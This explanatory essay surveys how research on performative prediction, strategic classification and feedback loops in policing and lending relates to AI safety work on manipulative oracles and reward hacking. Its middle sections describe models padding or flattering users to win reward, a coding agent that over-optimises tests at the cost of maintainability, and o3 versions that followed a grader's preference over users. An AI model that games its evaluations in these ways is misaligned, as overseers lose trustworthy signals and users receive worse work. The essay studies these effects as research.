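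Their narrower setting allowed a tighter bound on the distance between the honest and best-scoring forecasts. For the coin, their bound is 0.125, Perdomo and colleagues' general bound is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083. Perdomo and colleagues had also shown that regularization can bring the stable and optimal models closer together, but this remedy does not work for scoring rules. Adding a regularization penalty would make the rule improper, so it would reward misreporting even when the forecast had no influence.

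### Making forecasters compete

Another way to remove a forecast's influence is to ask what would happen under each action the reader might take. Once the action is fixed, the forecast no longer affects the outcome through the reader's choice. But it can still affect which action the reader takes.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 research on decision markets. A good result has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the reader chooses A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster says that A has only a 20% chance, the reader chooses B, which is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee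 that the reader identifies and takes the best action.

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If two forecasters both say A has a 20% chance, the reader chooses B and each forecaster gets zero. If one instead says 50%, and the reader goes by the more favourable forecast for each action, the reader chooses A. The honest forecaster can then expect to gain 0.22 points, and the other to lose the same amount. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the reader towards a predictable action, because this raises both forecasters' scores equally and the increases cancel out.

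Hudson proved that in every equilibrium of this contest, the reader takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

The experiments used a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately let the training algorithm exploit the forecasts' influence on the decision. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about the others, and the decision maker stopped benefiting from further training. Competition prevented this and reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. Hudson has not yet tested the method on real data.

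Hudson dates the concern about oracles to Armstrong and O'Rorke and credits Perdomo and colleagues with a more rigorous formulation. Perdomo and colleagues cited no AI safety research, though readers could easily take Hudson's account to mean that Armstrong and O'Rorke influenced them.

### An older answer from economics

Both literatures had predecessors. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because publishing them would change the economy. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, using a bank run as an example. In 1954 Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, showed that a public forecast can come true even when it affects the outcome.

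Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows from publishing forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. At p = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at p = 1 the outcome can't be above it. If R is continuous, the outcome must equal the forecast for some p from 0 to 1. For the coin, they are equal at 75%. The 1954 theorem thus guarantees that an honest forecast exists, but according to the 2023 result, a forecaster rewarded by score will usually choose a different one.

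Oesterheld and colleagues used the same kind of fixed-point argument but did not cite Merton, Simon, or Grunberg and Modigliani. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economic theory did not influence the development of statistics and machine learning either.

The 1954 papers proved that an accurate public forecast exists but did not show how to find one. Perdomo (2025), also first author of the 2020 paper, showed in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can find one efficiently, even if outcomes change abruptly in response to the forecast. The algorithm randomises its forecasts. Suppose that an event happens whenever the forecast is below 50% and never otherwise. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster who picks 49% or 51% at random will be right on average. Only a test fine enough to distinguish 49% from 51% would reveal the error.

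Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can be as bad as possible by the usual measure of accuracy, expected squared error. If an event's chance always equals the published forecast, a forecast of 50% is correct but has the largest expected error. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would also be correct, and would have no error because they make the outcome certain. Perdomo takes this to show that matching the outcomes is too weak a goal. People worried about oracles would see a different problem, which is that a forecaster might move to 0% or 100% to lower its error.

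Heitzig connects Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracles with both performative prediction and the 1954 papers. Heitzig aims to take away the oracle's choice among several self-fulfilling answers by having it report a set of probabilities selected by a rule fixed in advance. Heitzig does not try to stop forecasts from influencing people, since people consult an oracle to act on what they learn.

Under some conditions, the set is an interval from the probability without a forecast to the value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time without a forecast, repeated forecasting raises the probability towards 75%, as retraining did in the previous section, so the oracle reports 70% to 75%.

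The answer can be less helpful when there are several self-fulfilling values. Heitzig's main example is a startup whose founder and investors respond to a forecast of its success. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be self-fulfilling, and without a forecast its chance of success is 40%. Heitzig's basic rule gives a set that includes 10% but not 80% or 90%, because repeated forecasting from 40% leads downwards. A variant that includes all three gives an interval from 10% to 90%, which gives the founder very little information.

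### What three years of separation cost

The known duplication was small. The forum post reproduced special cases of two results, one showing that the best-scoring prediction can differ from the self-consistent one and the other limiting how far apart they can be. The overlap was discovered in time for the work to be rewritten as a paper, and the results on designing scoring rules were still new.

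*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, a 2022 paper by Chan, had already combined scoring rules with performative prediction, but the forum post's discussion of related work does not mention it. A literature search might have turned it up sooner. Oesterheld and colleagues discussed Chan's paper in 2023 and explained that it covered only yes-or-no predictions and particular forms of influence.

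It is harder to say what people failed to discover. Someone could have proved the results about honesty soon after February 2020, when the definitions of stable and optimal models became public. Hudson's work on competing forecasters might also have come sooner. But Oesterheld and colleagues started out wanting honest answers from an oracle. If they had started from performative prediction, they might have accepted its usual goal of minimising a given loss. Researchers in performative prediction were also aware of manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner when they note that the optimal model for a recommender system can be manipulative.

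None of these papers identifies a real system that did harm because its designers had not read the other literature. The citation gap has therefore probably caused only some duplicated proofs and perhaps a delay of two or three years in a small body of theory.

Since 2023, the two fields have cited each other, but only a few times. Perdomo's 2025 paper lists Oesterheld and colleagues among seven works on finding stable models. Heitzig, who writes about AI safety, does not cite Oesterheld and colleagues in the main text, although their earlier forum post began with the same problem of an oracle choosing among self-fulfilling answers.

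## Gaming a measure: strategic classification and reward hacking

Applicants in strategic classification and AI systems in reward hacking both game a measure, as does a forecaster who exaggerates to earn a higher score.

### A bank that expects gaming

Hardt and colleagues described a game in which one player, Jury, publishes a classifier and another, Contestant, responds. Contestant may change some features at a cost, and does so only if acceptance is worth more than that cost. Jury tries to judge Contestant by the original features, so every change counts as a distortion. One of their examples is the number of books in a pupil's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If a school selected pupils by this number, parents could raise it by buying books that no one reads.

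A credit score has the same weakness. Suppose applicants whose true score is at least 600 will repay a loan and the rest will default. Applicants can raise the score they show without becoming more likely to repay, and they value the loan enough to pay for up to 50 extra points. If the bank sets its cut-off at 600, applicants with true scores between 550 and 600 will raise their scores and get loans they won't repay. The bank therefore raises the cut-off to 650. Applicants with true scores of 600 or more can still reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

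To choose the new cut-off, the bank had to know what gaming costs. Hardt and colleagues' best results are for separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

The cost of moving from x to y is then a number for the destination minus a number for the starting point. In the credit example, each number is the score divided by 50, and a cost of 1 equals the value of the loan. For such costs, an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal classifier from past cases. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their model of the spammers' costs was quite inaccurate.

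The problem is much harder with other cost functions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, proves that no efficient algorithm can always find even a locally optimal classifier unless two classes of computational problems, P and PLS, are the same.

### Who pays for a stricter cut-off

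The bank is accurate again, but its good customers are paying for it. Someone with a true score of 610 now has to gain 40 points, which costs 80% of what the loan is worth. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt called the average of these costs the social burden:

burden = E[least cost of getting accepted | the person would repay].

If the true scores of good borrowers are evenly spread from 600 to 800, a quarter of them must pay to reach a cut-off of 650. Those borrowers pay half the value of a loan on average, so the average burden across all good borrowers is 12.5% of the value of a loan.

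Milli and colleagues proved that any cut-off that makes the bank more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming also increases the burden, provided that applicants who are more likely to repay always find it easier to reach the cut-off. As the cut-off rises, accuracy increases up to a single best point, here 650, and then falls, while the burden never falls. They recommend that institutions consider the whole range from 600 to 650. At 625, the bank still accepts bad borrowers with true scores from 575 to 600, but the burden is only about 3%. Compared with 650, this cut-off gives up half of the gain in accuracy and removes three quarters of the burden.

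They also suggest raising a cut-off gradually, because people need time to learn how to game a new rule. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied two groups, one of which can game a measure more easily than the other. Suppose that members of group A can raise their scores by up to 50 points and members of group B by only 25, and that the bank must use the same cut-off for both. The table gives the true scores of the people the bank misjudges, and the burden as a share of a loan's value.

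| Cut-off | Bad borrowers accepted, A | Bad borrowers accepted, B | Good borrowers refused, B | Burden on A | Burden on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550–600 | 575–600 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 625 | 575–600 | None | None | 3% | 6% |
| 650 | None | None | 600–625 | 12.5% | 25% |

A cut-off below 625 or above 650 only adds mistakes, so a sensible bank will choose one in between. Hu and colleagues proved that every mistake in this range favours group A. At 640, for example, the bank accepts bad borrowers from group A with true scores above 590 and refuses good borrowers from group B with true scores below 615. If the groups are equally large and their scores evenly spread, the bank makes the same number of mistakes anywhere in the range and has no reason to prefer one cut-off to another, though group B does much better at 625. But if points become harder to gain as the score rises, the bank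 makes the fewest mistakes with the strictest cut-off in the range, where its only mistake is to refuse good borrowers from group B.

Hu and colleagues found cases in which a subsidy meant to help group B leaves both groups worse off. The credit example can show how. If most applicants belong to group B, the bank makes the fewest mistakes with a cut-off of 625. If the bank then subsidises group B so that its members can afford to add 40 points to their scores, the best cut-off rises to 640. A good borrower in group B with a true score of 625 used to pay nothing and now pays more than a third of the loan's value, and no one in group B gains. Group A faces the same higher cut-off without a subsidy. Only the bank benefits, because it accepts fewer bad borrowers from group A.

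Milli and colleagues showed that a stricter cut-off can widen the difference in burden between groups even when gaming costs both the same. This happens if good borrowers in one group tend to have lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed a cost for raising them, so the study does not measure what either group spends on gaming.

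These two papers overlap considerably, though their authors wrote them independently for the same 2019 conference. Hu and colleagues, who belonged to the same research community, found the other paper within months, by November 2018, and cited it with a full paragraph comparing the two models.

### Rules that reward real effort

So far, gaming has included every change to a score, even when the borrower becomes safer, for example by finding steadier work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when an evaluator can get people to really improve. In their model, the evaluator sees only features, such as marks, and not the actions behind them. People divide a limited amount of effort among actions to get the best overall score.

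Their main example is a student who has a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 marks to the homework. Cheating raises the test mark fastest and copying raises the homework mark fastest, but the teacher can still get the student to study by counting both marks equally. An hour of study then adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

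This works because study improves both marks at once. If an hour of study added only 1 mark to each, the student could replace it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left over. No weighting would then make study worthwhile. For this example, the teacher can induce study if

s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂ ≥ 1,

where s₁ and s₂ are the marks that an hour of study adds to the test and the homework, and c₁ and c₂ are the marks from an hour of cheating and an hour of copying. The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second.

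Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that substitution of this kind is the only obstacle. If no other mix of actions produces features at least as good with less effort, some weighted sum of the features will induce the effort the evaluator wants. If such a mix exists, no rule that rewards better features will work, however complicated. Which case applies doesn't depend on how much effort people have available. For a bank, this means looking for several measures that steady work improves together and that tricks can improve only one at a time.

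Their result assumes that people know the rule and how their actions affect it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes this assumption and allows for more general costs.

### Causal features and another meaning of "alignment"

A bank could also try to use only features that cause repayment. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, give the example of income, which may help people repay. But education may predict repayment only because both depend on social background. If the bank rewards education, applicants may spend effort on something that won't help them repay.

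Suppose that people who earn more than $40,000 always repay, people who earn less than $20,000 never do, and whether people in between repay depends on circumstances the bank can't see. The bank requires an income of $40,000. If everyone in the middle can raise their income that far, they will, and then they will all repay. Góis and colleagues proved more generally that, under their assumptions, a strict classifier based on causal features makes no mistakes once people have responded to it, and that this remains true if people become willing to spend more.

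They contrast this with the social cost result, in which a higher score never makes anyone more likely to repay. If a higher score does make repayment more likely, and if people who game their way into a loan later suffer for it, applicants may be better off with a bank that anticipates their response. Góis and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data. The strict rule still burdens people in the middle who would have repaid anyway, because they must raise their incomes too. The theorem also assumes that everyone in the middle can make this change, so it does not cover a group like Hu and colleagues' group B.

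Góis and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that the long-term interests of the institution and of the people it judges coincide. AI safety researchers, by contrast, would call a classifier aligned if it did exactly what a bank wanted, even if the interests of the bank and its applicants still conflicted. The paper's review of related work covers strategic classification and causality, so it would be a mistake to count the paper as a link to AI safety because of its title.

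### When the model does the gaming

Developers often train a language model by having a second model, called a reward model, score its answers. The reward model learns from human ratings, so it picks up the raters' biases. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, the language model can score well by padding. If they like agreement, it can also do so by flattering the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

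In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which a measure can fail once someone optimises it. All four can affect a bank:

- Regressional: high scores are partly luck. If half of the variation in scores is noise, applicants who score 100 points above average are typically only about 50 points better in truth.
- Extremal: the measure breaks down at unusual values. A score based on people with two or three credit cards may mean nothing for someone with forty.
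- Causal: the measure and the goal go together without one causing the other, as with books in the home and success at school.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal exploits the measure, as applicants do when they game a published cut-off.

Research on strategic classification mostly studies the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, though work by Kleinberg and Raghavan and by Góis and colleagues also addresses the causal form. In reward hacking, all four forms can occur together. Even if the model isn't trying to fool anyone, training favours answers that scored well by luck, pushes the model towards unusual answers that the raters never saw, and encourages length as if it caused quality.

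### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, tried to show that reward hacking is unavoidable. They assume that good work has several qualities, that an evaluation measures only some of those that matter, that the AI agent responds to the evaluation, and that its resources are limited. Their fifth assumption is that an agent with several tools can go wrong in how it combines them, as well as in how it uses each one.

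The agent behaves as if it gave each quality the weight

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it
- (1 − λ)w if the evaluation does not.

Here w is the quality's real value to the developer, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang proved that the agent will put less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the developer wants.

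Suppose a coding agent should write programs that pass their tests and are easy to maintain. Both qualities are equally valuable, but the evaluation measures only test results. With w and r equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for passing tests and 0.5 for maintainability. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split of effort is 50–50. The agent instead spends 80% on passing tests and 20% on maintainability, which leaves the total value about 5% below its maximum. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99–1 and the loss is 23%.

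The proof is correct, but most of its conclusion is already in the definition of the weights, which makes unmeasured qualities count for less. The proof also assumes, though this is not among the five assumptions, that the agent improves each quality through a separate kind of effort. That doesn't hold in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of a student. The teacher never measures learning itself and gives only a single grade, yet can get the student to spend every hour on study because study raises both marks. Wang and Huang concede that links between qualities would weaken the distortion, but say that it persists as long as the links are imperfect. In the student example, the distortion can disappear completely even though the link between learning and marks is imperfect, since cheating also raises marks.

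In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, agents care only about the score, so the coding agent would spend nothing on maintainability. Wang and Huang's agent spends 20% on it because it partly shares the developer's aims. Including shared aims is useful for analysing trained models, since developers try to instil such aims directly.

Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting which qualities an agent will neglect, which divides the agent's weight for a quality by the developer's. Developers can often compute a reward model's weights from the model itself, but employers can rarely do anything similar for human staff. The index helps rank equally valuable qualities, but the rule that a value above 1 means too much effort is wrong. In the coding example, passing tests has an index of exactly 1, yet the agent gives it 80% of its effort instead of 50%.

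#### More tools, more ways to go wrong

Their second main result is about agents with many tools. If every pair of tools can interact, T tools give at least

T + T(T − 1)/2

qualities to check. That is 55 for ten tools and 5,050 for a hundred. A developer who adds one check per tool would measure 18% of the qualities in the first case and 2% in the second. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as tools multiply.

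The counting is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because their first result shows only that some distortion exists, not that it grows as the measured share falls. When the coding example is extended to many equally valuable qualities, the loss is largest, at just under 6%, when the evaluation measures a third of them. With ten tools it is about 5%, and with a hundred it is about 1%. The loss is small when almost nothing is measured because the agent spends most of its effort on unmeasured qualities and divides it among them correctly. Hacking would get worse if the few measured qualities gained much more weight as the number of tools grew. This could well happen in practice, but it is a further assumption.

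Wang and Huang also conjecture that agents above some level of ability will start to degrade the evaluation itself, for example by producing work too complex for the evaluator to judge. Above that level, a more capable agent could leave the developer worse off. They give a partial argument for the conjecture but do not claim to prove it.

### The same economics, eight years apart

Both lines of work descend from principal–agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to act in its interest when it can't observe what the other does. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. George Baker showed in 1992 how basing pay on an imperfect measure distorts behaviour. Wang and Huang build on both papers and describe their first result as an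 instance of Holmström and Milgrom's.

Kleinberg and Raghavan had already compared their model with Holmström and Milgrom's work. The closest predecessor they discuss is a model by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz, who asked whether an agent could replace an action with others at a lower cost. Kleinberg and Raghavan also wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had applied the principal–agent framework to machine learning classifiers in the way they did.

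Wang and Huang's 21 references include the economists, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and several papers on reward hacking, but no work on strategic classification. They therefore brought the economics of the early 1990s into machine learning a second time, without using the version that Kleinberg and Raghavan had published eight years earlier.

Other safety researchers took their theory from biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which George Price devised in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average is

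Δz̄ = Cov(s, z)/s̄,

where z is the trait, s is the score that decides what spreads, and s̄ is the average score. Suppose that half of a model's answers are polite, and that polite answers average 0.6 points and blunt ones 0.4 because the polite ones happen to be correct more often. If answers spread in proportion to their scores, 60% will be polite after one round, though nobody rewarded politeness. The paper distinguishes this from reward hacking because the reward need not target the trait that spreads.

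Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar purpose. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find which pressures produce misaligned traits, so that developers can remove the cause.

### What changes when the applicant is a trained model

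The bank's stricter cut-off works because applicants can afford to raise their scores by only 50 points. American credit scores usually stop at 850, so if applicants could afford 250 extra points, the bank would have to require a perfect score. If they could afford more, no cut-off would separate good borrowers from bad ones. A model in training has no such fixed limit, since more training and better tools let it raise its score further. Hardt and colleagues' remedy can therefore protect an evaluation against a model of known ability, but gives no lasting protection against one that keeps improving.

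Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition holds up better because it doesn't depend on how much effort the agent has, but it requires a complete list of the agent's possible actions. Suppose the student discovers where the teacher keeps the answers, and an hour spent stealing them raises the test and homework marks by 3 each. The student can now replace an hour of study with 40 minutes of theft, and no weighting of the marks will prevent it. A capable model may find actions that its developers never listed, and each new tool increases the number of actions it can try.

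Góis and colleagues' theorem applies even if people will spend any amount, which makes it attractive for AI. But the theorem requires a measure that a model can improve only by doing the work, and such measures are rare. Wang and Huang suggest formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification, as one setting where an evaluation might cover everything that matters.

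Another difference is that applicants read the rule and decide how to respond, while training selects whatever behavior scored well. A model could learn a habit that happens to earn reward, or it could learn to work out what its grader prefers and supply that. Only the second resembles an applicant in strategic classification. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this second behavior in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Later versions followed the grader's preference more.

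The result may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, which did not find the effect. One possible explanation comes from a toy model in the post *Physics of RL*, in which training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit that increases reward on one task may not help on another, but working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. It is unknown whether this explains the difference between o3 and Olmo 3.

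### Who bears the cost of a stricter test

Little work was duplicated. Two groups applied the economics of incentives to machine learning, and the second did not mention, and may not have known, that the first had worked out when a rule can induce real effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition would have helped Wang and Huang see that reward hacking is sometimes avoidable and ask which evaluations avoid it. Strategic classification usually assumes a known set of possible changes, each requiring a known amount of effort or money. Reward hacking research could help extend it to applicants who use AI to find new ways of raising their scores, or who overwhelm the evaluator.

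Wang and Huang's paper has no counterpart to the social burden, even though Milli and Dragan also worked on alignment. Its model has one developer with one set of values, and it counts a loss only when that developer gets less than it could. It therefore leaves out any burden that a stricter evaluation may place on users, as a bank's higher cut-off does on applicants.

Suppose a developer finds its chatbot padding answers and changes the reward model to penalise length. Padding declines, but good answers that need to be long now score worse too. The chatbot becomes less useful to beginners who need each step explained, but not to experts who want short replies. The developer could measure this difference as Milli and colleagues did, by finding how much a good answer has to change to score well and comparing the result across groups of users.

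Hu and colleagues' result suggests also checking error rates separately for each type of task. If a model can inflate its scores more easily on essays than on mathematical proofs, a single pass mark for both will tend to let through weak essays and reject sound proofs. Lowering the mark passes more sound proofs but also more weak essays. People who rely on the proofs would notice the difference, but a developer who looks only at the overall error rate may not, just as the bank saw no difference between 625 and 650.

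## Feedback loops and delayed harm, from policing and lending to language models

A system's decisions can change its later data even when nobody is gaming a measure, because they affect which cases it receives next and what those cases look like. Fairness researchers have worked out how this happens with police patrols, loans and services that lose users. AI safety researchers have studied similar loops in recommender systems and language models.

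### How patrols create their own evidence

Ensign and colleagues modelled predictive policing as an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two neighbourhoods the crime was recorded in. Every day the police department draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

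Suppose a patrol finds a crime 40% of the time in neighbourhood A and 20% of the time in neighbourhood B. If patrols were split in proportion to crime, A would get two thirds of them. The record starts with ten crimes in each neighbourhood. The department sends out 100 patrols a week and splits them in proportion to the recorded crimes. In the first week each neighbourhood gets 50 patrols, which find 20 crimes in A and 10 in B. The record now shows 30 crimes in A and 20 in B, so A gets 60 patrols in the second week. The table continues the calculation, using averages instead of random outcomes.

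| Week | Patrols sent to A | Patrols sent to A with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 57% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 61% |
| 5 | 73% | 62% |
| 40 | 90% | 66% |
| Long run | 100% | 67% |

By the fourth week, neighbourhood A gets more than its share of patrols, and eventually it gets all of them, although a third of the crime is in B. If both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, the final split depends on chance, and a department that starts with one recorded crime in each is equally likely to end up with any split.

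Ensign and colleagues' correction makes each discovery count for less in places that officers visit more. When a patrol finds a crime in A, the department adds it to the record only with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and the reverse for B. If p is A's share, the average additions per patrol are

A: p × 0.4 × (1 − p)  B: (1 − p) × 0.2 × p.

Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so the record grows by two crimes in A for every one in B, however patrols are divided. The correction changes only the algorithm's input data, so a department could apply it without access to the software's inner workings.

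Residents' reports of crime do not depend on patrols, so they weaken the loop, but they do not remove it. If residents in the example also report ten crimes a week in A and five in B, and the department makes no correction, A's share settles at about 84%, which is better than 100% but still well above two thirds.

### Evidence from real cities

Oakland's police records were already badly skewed. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared them with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. PredPol, the commercial algorithm they tested, would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

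To simulate the loop, they added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent officers, and gave it the new data. Its forecasts for the targeted areas then rose further above those for the rest of the city. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the feedback but not its strength in Oakland.

Some readers objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replied that the Oakland data included incidents without an arrest, and that crime reports are also uneven. A later simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues supports the second point, since it predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less crime, regardless of how much crime there was.

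The Los Angeles police ran a randomised trial in three of their divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 small target areas, without knowing whether an algorithm or a police analyst had chosen them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the target areas on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

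This is useful evidence about arrests, but the trial could easily have missed a runaway loop. The two kinds of day were assigned at random in the same divisions, so a slow distortion of the crime record could have affected the maps on both. The algorithm also forecast burglary and car crime, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom co-founded PredPol, warn that the result may not hold for arrest data or for offences that police have more discretion to pursue. The trial also does not show that either method was fair, since it only compared the two.

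That comparison matters because a department that gives up its algorithm still has to send officers somewhere. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* and found feedback loops both in predictive policing and in the older hot-spot method, which uses simpler statistics to find high-crime areas. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might reverse the ranking. When trained on all the crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol and one simpler method sent more officers to White neighbourhoods on average. The group harmed by the loop therefore depends on the city and its records.

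A single measurement of unfairness would miss a bias that starts small and grows quickly. *FairSense* (2025), a method for analysing long-term fairness by simulation, measures how much the unfairness between police districts increases during a run.

### When a fairness rule lowers credit scores

In lending, a rule meant to help a group can harm that group. Liu and colleagues modelled a single round of loans, in which anyone the bank turns down keeps the same credit score.

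In their simulation with American credit scores, repaying added 75 points and defaulting subtracted 150, so the expected change for a borrower who repays with probability ρ is 225ρ − 150. As in the earlier loan example, an extra loan harms the borrower on average if the chance of repayment is below two in three.

Liu and colleagues' outcome curve shows how a group's average score changes as the bank lends to more of its members, starting with those most likely to repay. In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 people, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, 30 have a 60% chance, and 40 have a 40% chance. The bank again gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so its break-even repayment probability is still 80%, and it would choose to lend only to the first 10 people.

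| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score | Compared with the bank's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 | The bank's own choice |
| 30% | +9 | Better |
| 60% | +4.5 | Worse, though the average still rises |
| 80% | −7.5 | Worse, and the average falls |

Liu and colleagues call the third case relative harm and the fourth active harm. The curve rises while each new borrower has more than a two-in-three chance of repaying, then falls.

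Demographic parity, a fairness rule, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Suppose one group is nine times as large as the other, 80% of the larger group's members repay with a probability of 95%, and the rest of that group are very poor risks. The bank could obey the rule by lending to only 10% of each group, but it would lose most of its good customers. It earns more by lending to 80% of each group and accepting losses on the smaller one, whose average score then falls by 7.5 points. Liu and colleagues proved that the smaller the disadvantaged group is, the further the rule can push the bank in this direction.

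Another rule, equal opportunity, makes the bank lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group. Neither rule is always safer. With the real credit scores, when the bank lost 4 times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as no rule. When the bank lost 10 times as much, neither rule lowered the average. Such a bank needs a repayment probability of 91% to break even, so it lends much less under any rule.

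Fairness rules help in more situations when a bank underestimates how reliably a disadvantaged group repays and so lends that group too little. These results are therefore not a case against such rules. Liu and colleagues also suggest aiming directly to raise the group's average score as far as possible within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, that would mean lending to 30% of the group.

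"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that a bank with no fairness rule never causes active harm in its model. But the proof assumes that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable for the bank than to avoid lowering the borrower's credit score on average. A lender that charged enough interest to profit from borrowers with even odds of repaying would break this assumption, and could make money while their scores fell.

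#### Fairness over many rounds

In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) extended this model to many rounds and asked what fairness costs the lender. They count a policy as fair if it keeps the difference between the groups' average scores within a set limit. In a single round, a strict limit can cost the lender nearly all of its profit, even when the two groups start out almost identical.

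Over many rounds, the cost can be small if the lender follows what they call an investment policy and lends to everyone whose score should rise on average, including people who lose it money at first. Suppose a borrower has a 75% chance of repaying and each loan raises that chance by one percentage point. With the gains and losses above, the lender can expect to lose 0.25 on the first loan, so it would never make that loan if it judged each one separately. But it can expect to break even on the sixth loan and to have recovered its earlier losses by the eleventh.

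In Jabbari and Wang's simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the investment policy reduced the difference between the groups and earned more than the three alternatives they tried. The policy works partly because scores have a maximum, so the other group can catch up once the better-off group reaches it. Their proofs also need further assumptions. One version requires that defaults be rare among the people the bank invests in, and that people with the maximum score never default. The simulation did not meet all of these conditions, so the result may hold more widely than the proofs show.

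However, the policy gives nothing to people whose scores a loan would probably lower. In the group of 100 above, 70 people would never get a loan and their scores would never change. The theorem requires a fairness limit loose enough to allow for their scores. A real bank would also have to keep its borrowers long enough to profit from them, and some would move to a competitor once their scores had improved.

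### Groups that leave

A group can also drop out of the data because its members stop using a service. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied a system that retrains on its current users. The worse it serves users, the more likely they are to leave. The system has no record of which group each user belongs to.

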